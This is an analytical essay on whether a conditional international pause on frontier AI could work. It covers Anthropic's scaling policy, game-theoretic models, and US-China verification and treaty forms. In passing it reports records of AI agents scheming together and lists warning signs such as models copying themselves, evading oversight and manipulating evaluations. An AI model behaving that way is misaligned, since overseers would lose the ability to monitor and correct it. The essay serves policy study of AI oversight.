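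Safety researchers would have only weaker models to work with during such a pause. Amodei objected to stopping in 2023 for this reason, and Lifland and colleagues also see value in more time with AI capable enough to help with safety research. The objection is much weaker now. METR obtained about 1,300 records of agents scheming together from the Hugging Face attack alone, far more than its investigators could read. Models at a fifth of the dangerous level would presumably misbehave in some of the ways that matter, though researchers could not be sure that methods that worked on them would work on stronger models.

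Halting development nine months too early would also postpone cures and other benefits of future models by about nine months, if development then resumed at its old pace. That may be too long for a sick person to wait. But the nine months would be a loss only if governments had overestimated the danger or the delay, and they would probably not know at the time whether they had.

Development might also catch up quickly after a pause, which would reduce both the benefits lost and the safety gained. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that better algorithms account for a little over half of frontier progress. If a one-year pause stopped large training runs but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, developers could recover between six and seven months of progress soon after it ended, so the pause would have gained a little over five months. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly with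 less compute for experiments, but new chips would accumulate during the pause and make the rebound larger.

A pause that covered algorithms and chips would avoid most of this, but enforcing it would be more intrusive. Otherwise the parties would need to limit how fast developers could scale up again, because a model might cross the next threshold within weeks of the restart, before the institutes had finished testing the previous model.

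## Would companies and governments stop when the trigger is reached?

A trigger set early enough still fails if the parties keep developing AI after it is met. No state has had to decide whether to halt its own frontier models under an agreement. The closest precedent is Anthropic's published promise to pause, which the company withdrew after more than two years, before having to pause.

### The promise Anthropic made and withdrew

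In its first scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said it was acting unilaterally. In a footnote to the policy, it added that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

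The promise did have an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's later versions. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and press the US government to act. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began by describing the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

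Anthropic dropped that language in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

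Anthropic also had reasons besides competition. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, and it thought one company might be unable to build the safeguards for its higher levels. It cited a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

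The new policy replaces the old one's single set of promises with two lists. The first contains what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the second what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors. For example, once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should have to make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic aspires to meet that standard but does not promise to do so alone. It does promise to keep thorough records of its AI development, run ambitious security research and test its models' alignment systematically.

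Anthropic also began publishing a risk report every three to six months, in which it estimates the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to continue. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must also approve the decision.

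Anthropic also added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But such a goal is much easier to keep than a promise to pause, because Anthropic can meet it without letting a competitor get ahead.

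### What would still make Anthropic delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has an appendix with a table of commitments that depend on competitors. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
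| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment to delay does not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close to the threshold and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals, so it would not have to delay. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remained free to pause in other cases and would "strongly consider" doing so.

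Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research twice as its models approached it. The February test was two years of AI progress in one. In April the company specified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Since July, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress from slowing.

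The company had a reason for each change, and allowing expectations to count made the threshold easier to meet. But the company was still redefining the threshold as it approached it.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. In the earlier filing, Anthropic also said it might rewrite the policy, according to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026).

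The finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI points out that the February definition had previously marked the higher of Anthropic's two levels for AI research. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to put much stronger safeguards in place before reaching that level, or pause. The new policy required more monitoring, security research and outside review. Anthropic did slow down at the end of the month, when it postponed a training run and, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic therefore accepted some delay near the threshold without a binding promise, but it also decided how much delay to accept.

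### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics complain that Anthropic let people believe its commitment was binding, then abandoned the commitment when it became inconvenient. Anthropic's own statements from 2023 support the first charge. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it, even though an exception for careless rivals had always made the commitment conditional.

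It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop than that it broke it. The company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change openly before the policy required it to pause. But the difference matters little to anyone who had relied on the promise, and it shows that a party that can amend its own trigger can escape it without violating it.

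Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that the company would pause. But they regretted losing what a pause could have achieved. A company that stops work on its best product sends a costly and believable warning, and they did not expect a report admitting unacceptable risk to have the same effect. They also argued that if Anthropic believes collective action is the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

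Other companies also made safety commitments that depended on what their rivals did. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a rival developed or released a system with the same dangerous capability without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind set fewer conditions in its framework of February 2025, which said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

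OpenAI's rule is the better of the two. Two companies that both followed it could not push each other into lowering their safety standards, because each would have to stay safer than the other. A third company without such a rule could still push both to lower theirs.

### Would governments do any better?

This history may show that a trigger binding only one company fails under competition, and that the trigger therefore has to be international. Anthropic's choices support this reading. It kept the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it had put in place in May 2025, which it could maintain alone, and dropped the promise that might have made it fall behind. It still commits to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its serious rivals are careful.

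In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). A treaty could provide those conditions. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. The delays Anthropic accepted in November count somewhat against his view, though they were small.

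The opposing reading is that governments face the same pressure and would also rewrite the threshold as models approached it. The United States would worry about falling behind China much as Anthropic worries about falling behind OpenAI. A treaty would not by itself resolve ambiguous test results or secure model weights against state hackers, the other problems that led Anthropic to change course. Anthropic's old policy also gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, and a government whose companies led the field would have the same incentive.

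American thresholds have not lasted well so far. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order, which contained the reporting threshold. That May, his administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Framework. These decisions are weak evidence about how a treaty would fare, because neither rule would have halted development and a change of president explains both decisions. They do show that a threshold can disappear for reasons unrelated to danger.

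The EU's limit on budget deficits is a closer parallel. Member countries had agreed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and by 2003 France and Germany, the two largest members, were both above the limit. The European Commission recommended moves towards sanctions, but finance ministers put the procedure on hold, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules.

Governments sometimes tighten a rule after agreeing to it. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000. But industry was finding substitutes, and no country expected to gain a lasting strategic advantage by holding out. A government that thinks an AI model could decide the balance of power would have a stronger reason to hold out.

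Parties to a treaty have less freedom than a company to change the terms. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy after consulting the trust, without asking any competitor. A state usually needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty, though it can still leave. Anthropic has suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. The United States left the main one in August 2019, six months after giving notice, having accused Russia of violating it. At METR's rate, AI capability would grow about 2.6-fold in six months, but notice of withdrawal at least warns the other side. Anthropic's rivals would not necessarily get a warning if it quietly changed how it interpreted a test.

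Competition is the best explanation for why Anthropic dropped its promise, which is a strong reason to include every major developer in a pause. But governments might still break a promise to stop, depending on what each expects the others to do and how dangerous each thinks it is to continue.

### A two-player example

Suppose two players, either companies or countries, each choose whether to stop or continue. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one continues, it gains 10 and the other loses 20. If both continue, neither gets ahead. Each player that continues also adds an independent chance *p* of a disaster in which each player loses 100.

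At *p* = 12%, continuing is worth 10 − 12 = −2 if the rival stops, so it is better to stop. If the rival continues, stopping is worth −20 − 12 = −32. Continuing as well raises the chance of disaster to 1 − 0.88<sup>2</sup>, or 22.6%, and so is worth −22.6, which is better than −32. Each player should therefore stop only if the other does. The table gives one player's expected result at three levels of risk.

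| *p* | Continue while the rival stops | Continue while the rival continues | Stop while the rival continues | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −9.8 | −25 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 12% | −2 | −22.6 | −32 | Stop only if the rival stops |
| 30% | −20 | −51 | −50 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

The best choice changes at *p* = 10%, where the gain from continuing alone equals the added risk, and again at about 28%. (Above about 72% a player would continue if its rival did, because the rival would probably cause the disaster anyway.)

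A treaty trigger matters most in the middle case, at 12%, where neither player wants to cheat as long as the other complies. They lack only confidence in each other, which a clear trigger with inspections could provide. At 30% both would stop without a treaty. At 5% both would be better off stopping together than racing, but each could gain 5 by cheating, so signing a treaty would not by itself change what they do.

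At *p* = 12%, though, a player should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 83% likely to stop. At *p* = 20%, it needs to be only 29% sure. Having more rivals makes it harder to be confident that all of them will stop. If a company has five rivals and each has an independent 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is only 59%.

A long delay requires a low trigger, which is meant to go off before the danger is obvious, but players are more willing to stop once the danger is obvious. If each government considers only the risk from its next model, it may still be in the 5% row when the trigger is met. To get both governments to stop, a treaty has to either make them consider the risk over the whole path ahead or penalise cheating.

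Different beliefs about *p* can also undo the agreement. Suppose one player believes that *p* is 12% and the other believes it is 5%. The second will continue whatever the first does. The first can foresee this and will continue too, even though it thinks the race carries a 22.6% chance of disaster. If the first instead believes *p* is 30%, it will stop and be left behind. Two players who both believe *p* is 12% can also fail to stop if each thinks the other believes it is 5%. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than the beliefs in these examples.

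The example leaves out the benefits of AI that do not come from beating a rival. If continuing also gave each player benefits worth 12, through better medicine and economic growth, a race at *p* = 5% would be worth about 2 to each, and both would prefer it to a joint halt. A government that saw AI this way would have no reason to sign, even with better enforcement.

### Making it costly to back out

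A treaty's designers can change some of these numbers. At *p* = 5%, a penalty of 6 for continuing would turn the cheat's gain of 5 into a loss of 1, so each player would stop if the other did. Paying companies for some of the business they lose during a halt would also make continuing relatively less attractive. Catching a cheat quickly could let the other side resume before it had lost much ground. Being left behind might then mean a loss of 5 instead of 20, and at *p* = 12% each player would stop whatever its rival did.

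Penalties are unlikely to deter anyone if governments have to agree to impose them each time. The EU had this problem with its deficit rules, so in 2011 it changed how most penalties on euro countries are decided. A penalty proposed by the Commission now takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it.

A treaty on AI could work the same way. Permission to run a large training cluster might expire every 90 days unless the AISIs had cleared the developer's latest model. If the trigger were met and governments did nothing, training would stop. A government that wanted to continue would have to openly order the cluster to keep running without a permit.

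However, automatic rules shift the pressure onto whoever decides whether they apply. In 2016, after Spain and Portugal missed their deficit targets, the European Commission itself recommended that they pay no fine. Under an AI treaty, governments might similarly pressure the AISIs not to find that a model had met the trigger.

Outside judges can help if they do not depend on the party they are judging. Under its current policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers who have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, as METR did in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold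 for automated research.

The disagreement was narrow. Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to Zinner. Most of the researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. If a treaty had required a halt at 2, billions of dollars might have depended on a difference of 0.03.

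METR published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a sensible precaution for a company, but a foreign government would be reluctant to halt its own projects based on evidence it could not see. Assessors that both governments trusted would need to see the same material, under rules that kept them from passing on technical secrets. They would also need the power to make binding decisions, whereas METR's findings did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

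Judges of this kind would also make it harder for two governments' beliefs about *p* to diverge, because each would know what evidence the other had seen. The governments could still disagree about the risk. Publishing the judges' findings would make it more embarrassing for a government to ignore them.

Parties can also make a promise more believable by making some of the concessions early. They could declare their large data centres, let foreign inspectors in, or delay the use of each new model for a few months. If they divided the concessions into ten equal stages, a party that was cheated at the first stage would lose about 2 instead of 20 and could stop there. Each completed stage would give both sides a reason to expect the next.

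A step is good evidence that a company intends to pause only if a company without that intention would be unlikely to take it. A company that never intended to pause could easily accept a 14-day wait like Anthropic's. It would be less likely to accept a six-month wait, which could lose it the lead. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If that framework included a delay that would seriously hurt the company, it would be better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than another statement in favour of slowing down.

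Cooperating in small steps is least reliable at the end, when the next step is to halt the most valuable model anyone has built, because a party that cheats then has little future cooperation to lose. A treaty could reserve benefits for those who comply, such as access to advanced chips, shared safety research and a say in when to resume. A country that kept training would lose these benefits, though it might still go ahead if it expected to win outright.

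## Could the United States and China agree on a trigger and verify it?

Before relying on a conditional pause, the United States and China would each have to know whether the other's models had met the trigger and whether the other had then stopped. Satellites and chip records can provide strong evidence that a country has stopped training, but very little evidence of what its unreleased models can do.

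### What each side would have to see

To check a compute cap, inspectors need to know how many chips a country has, where its data centres are, how much power they draw and what the chips have been computing. Large training runs are hard to hide. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 12,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months. If each chip, including its server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 17 megawatts, roughly what 14,000 American homes use.

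Better algorithms make it easier to hide the training of an equally capable model. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match that model two years later with about 340 chips and less than half a megawatt. That cluster would fit in one room. If governments lower a cap to keep up with better algorithms, compliance therefore gets harder to check every year.

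A capability trigger would also require each side to know about the other's unreleased models, their test results and whether the testing was honest. A developer could cheat by presenting its second-best model, making little effort to draw out the model's abilities, or leaving out bad results. A digital fingerprint of the weights would solve a small part of this problem. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so testers could confirm that the model in use is the one they examined, but they still would not know whether the developer had a better one.

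Honest testing also exposes secrets. Anyone with full access to a model's weights can copy it. A rival could infer roughly what the country could attack from a model's high score at finding software flaws, and a government that uses the model for military planning would not want foreigners testing it. Compute inspections expose much less, which is a practical argument for a compute cap even though compute is the cruder measure of danger.

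### Ways of checking

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Who bought the chips and roughly where they are | What the chips compute; smuggled chips | Sales records exist, but older chips would need counting on site |
| Remote sensing | Large data centres, their power lines and cooling | Small clusters; whether a site is training models or serving customers | Available now |
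| Inspections | Chips, records and staff at declared sites | Undeclared sites | Familiar from other industries, but neither country has a right to enter the other's sites |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and how staff test and use them | Anything outside the host company | Begun at Anthropic, untried between rival states |

Chip tracking is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. A chip can also help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away.

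China has reason to distrust chip tracking. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. A tracker that verified a treaty could also help Washington enforce its export controls. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Those controls leave fewer advanced chips in China to count, but they also give Beijing less reason to cooperate with verification.

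Inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they work alongside lab and data-centre employees, question them and examine the hardware. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That seems fair for a declared site, but inspectors would have to find a secret data centre before they could examine it.

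Inspectors can check training records by sampling. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that an inspector could pick some intervals at random and repeat the computation. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeated 60 would catch at least one false interval about 95% of the time. But both sides would have to trust the computer used for the check, and the method does not cover training runs that the developer never recorded.

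Only evaluators embedded in AI companies would see much of what a capability trigger depends on. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. But a Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would be well placed to steal its methods, and an American evaluator would pose the same risk at DeepSeek. The two governments might find evaluators from a third country more acceptable, but they would have to agree on the country. Even METR, an American organisation that Anthropic had chosen to let in, had to leave most of its best evidence out of its published findings.

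Imperfect verification can still be useful. In the two-player example with a 12% risk, a player should stop if it is at least about 83% sure that its rival will. Suppose it starts 60% sure, and inspections catch 80% of cheaters but wrongly flag 10% of honest players. A clean inspection then raises its confidence to 87%, which is enough. If inspections caught only half of cheaters, a clean result would raise its confidence to only 73%, and the player should keep going.

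### The incident channel and the Accord

So far, the two governments have agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but also for Chinese officials to be careful about what they disclose.

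In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles, though experts they cite see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

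The leaders accepted the idea during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two sides agreed to set up an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words but called the technology "Super Intelligence", the name Trump prefers.

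Neither text contains a trigger, a threshold or a duty to slow down or stop. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), there is also no public explanation of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel could still save time under a later treaty if it carried warnings faster than the public tip-off address that OpenAI used in the Medicare case.

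Before the summit, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that efforts to control AI needed time more than anything else, and that the United States and China could begin to create more of it there. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

Bessent said in November that the two countries had launched the new dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. In it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would come closer to a trigger than incident reports do. But a rule that applied only at release would miss models that companies use internally,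 including those that help build the next generation.

Chinese officials have been open to talks but have not proposed a halt. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In his reported remarks, he mentioned neither thresholds nor a slowdown. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that it must develop under human control. Xi's principle addresses the danger that Barten's treaty is meant to prevent, but it doesn't specify when development should stop.

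Chinese researchers have gone further on capability thresholds than China's diplomats. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk framework with "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The framework is not binding, but it suggests that the idea of a capability threshold would be familiar to Chinese negotiators.

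On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says the accord has four layers of controls and audits and that the signatories left room for later legislation. Amodei says it also encouraged industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

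*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. The Accord's reported terms also include no capability at which a company must stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord does not involve China, but its audits could help with a later treaty because American companies would already be used to having outsiders examine their controls.

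### Wagman's warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes something much closer to a shared trigger in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She argues that the two countries do not need to agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI. They could still agree that neither gains from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help to cause a biological catastrophe. She would have them negotiate when to slow or stop AI development instead of how fast it should advance.

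Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree on early warning signs in advance. If the signs showed that AI was approaching a dangerous capability faster than safeguards could keep up, "specified development steps slow or pause before that capability is reached". Some of the proposal's examples would be much easier for a rival to check than others.

| Warning sign | How a rival could check it |
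|---|---|
| Unusual increases in computing power | Satellites, power use and chip sales |
| Sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Its own tests, if the model is available; otherwise the developer's results |
| Rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself | Company records and access to staff |
| More sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations | The full records of those evaluations |
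| Practices that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing | Evaluators inside the company |

Outsiders can reliably detect only the first sign, and better algorithms make that sign less informative. The plan also leaves room for argument over whether safeguards are keeping up and whether a given sign calls for slowing or pausing. Its advantage over a single threshold is that a developer would have to suppress several signs at once.

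Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that a government acting in its own interest would comply. She also points out that embedded evaluators solve the verification problem inside a laboratory, but not between rival states.

The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group she used to chair, suggests one way to penalize countries that don't comply. It is an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, and its members include the United States and China. Members assess each other's rules and publish lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks warier of dealing with those countries. The body does this without a treaty, but it decides by consensus. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership but did not grant Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia. An AI body that needed American and Chinese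 consent would have the same trouble acting against those two countries, the ones that matter most.

### Plan A and Anthropic's conditions

The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes a package of policies that includes an international effort to pace frontier AI development. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates AI at home. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that starting with American rules and extending them abroad might be better in practice. They thought most of their ideas for the United States were also promising internationally, with some changes.

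One idea is to require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that they could not easily use that compute for secret work on capabilities. Publication would suit an agreement between rivals because China could check part of an American company's work without sending inspectors, though it would also give China the research.

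The government would tighten or relax these shares according to a combined index of AI capability, which would include some private tests that developers could not train for. This is a trigger with many small steps, so a disputed measurement would matter less than if a single number decided between full speed and a halt. Two governments could each calculate the index, but they would have to share the private tests with each other while keeping them from their own companies. That might be hard where a government and its leading developers work closely.

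Lifland and colleagues would ideally have independent assessors judge each company's risk directly. Their example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per month, which compounds to about 11% over a year, more than 5,000 times what Barten would allow a single model. They offer the figure only as an illustration, but the gap shows that two governments could agree to use risk as the indicator and still be far apart on the limit. They also warn that subjective assessments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government, and a rival government would worry about both possibilities.

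In June 2026, Anthropic offered to support a pause if its main rivals at home and abroad joined in and others could verify who had stopped. Anthropic cannot arrange that verification by itself, because an American company cannot inspect a Chinese competitor. The offer therefore depends on the kind of agreement that the September summit did not produce.

### Could the AISIs be the judges?

Scholefield and colleagues would leave the decision about risk to the AI safety institutes (AISIs). The existing institutes have some of the necessary skills but little of the authority. The American and British institutes have tested models before release, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but they did so with the developers' agreement. A company that expected a bad result could in principle withhold its model.

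The American institute would also struggle to appear neutral. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that a body with that task would halt an American model. The British institute has no leading national developer to protect, but it belongs to a close American ally.

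China's counterpart in international meetings, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions without regulatory powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has those powers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the country's mandatory registration and testing of models as part of the most extensive AI regulation in the world, and thinks it has not dramatically slowed innovation. But those rules deal largely with illegal content and cover services offered to the public, so they would not apply to a dangerous model that a company kept for its own researchers.

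The American centre has relevant tests but cannot make companies take them. The Chinese regulator has the power to compel companies, but it has been testing mostly for something else. Neither can inspect an unreleased model in the other country. To judge whether a treaty's trigger had been met, both would need new powers from their governments and enough staff to test every leading model on time.

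As a first trial, the two countries could each test the same downloadable model and compare their conclusions. If they couldn't agree about a model that both could examine completely, they would be unlikely to agree about a secret one. The American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 without needing China's help, because anyone can download the weights. Chinese institutes have a harder task with the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private and do not offer their services in China.

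Carnegie thinks both countries would benefit from sharing advances in testing, and that China may well produce some of them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that such cooperation also has risks. For instance, a detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons contains some of the information needed to make them, so a trial should probably test for a less dangerous capability.

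### Trusting one's own measurements

Sceptics doubt that either government would accept the other's finding. If a Chinese institute declared an American model too dangerous, Washington would suspect an attempt to stop the leader in AI. If the American centre cleared the model, Beijing would suspect a cover-up.

Supporters can reply that each side need only trust its own measurements. Arms-control treaties have long worked partly this way, and one of them used a threshold. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Each used seismometers to estimate the size of the other's explosions. During the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the officials had misjudged how the rock at the Soviet site carried the shock. In 1988 each country measured an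 explosion at the other's test site. The treaty did not come into force until 1990.

That history supports both sides of the argument. The two countries did not need to trust each other, but they did need to agree on how to interpret their instrument readings, which required access. The United States and China can each count the other's chips and monitor its power use largely without help, but neither has an equivalent of the seismometer for measuring the capabilities of an unreleased model.

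A treaty could avoid part of the verification problem by requiring each country to declare when its own model has met the trigger. The other country would then only have to check that training had stopped. A false declaration would hurt the country that made it, because that country would have to stop training too. A country that was behind might still make one to slow the leader. But if a weaker model had really met the trigger, the leader's stronger model should meet it too, and the leader could test its own model on its own computers.

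A country that reaches the trigger and hides it is a worse problem. Whistleblowers might expose it. The other country could also test its rival's public models and adjust for the better ones the rival is probably hiding. If companies keep a model for six months before release, and capability doubles every 131 days, the hidden frontier is about 2.6 times as capable as the newest public model, so a trigger based on public models could be set 2.6 times lower than one based on all models. This adjustment stops working if developers respond by keeping their best models private for longer, which Westover fears safety cases would also encourage.

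### Which form an agreement could take

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the AI leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Harold Koh is a former legal adviser to the US State Department. The United States can make an international commitment in several ways, and the faster ones are generally weaker.

| Form | Approval needed in the United States | Earlier example |
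|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate | New START, 2010 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | The 1972 interim agreement limiting nuclear missiles |
| Executive agreement | The president, within existing powers | The hotline with Moscow, 1963 |
| Political commitment | None, and it is not legally binding | The AI incident channel, 2026 |
| Matching unilateral steps | None, unless they need a new law | Cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |

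A president could probably agree with China to exchange test results and chip records without going through Congress. Ordering private companies to stop training whenever a trigger was met would be harder to defend in court without a statute. Congress could therefore pass a law in advance that lets the government halt training, such as the one Amodei has outlined, and leave the president to negotiate with China over when to use it.

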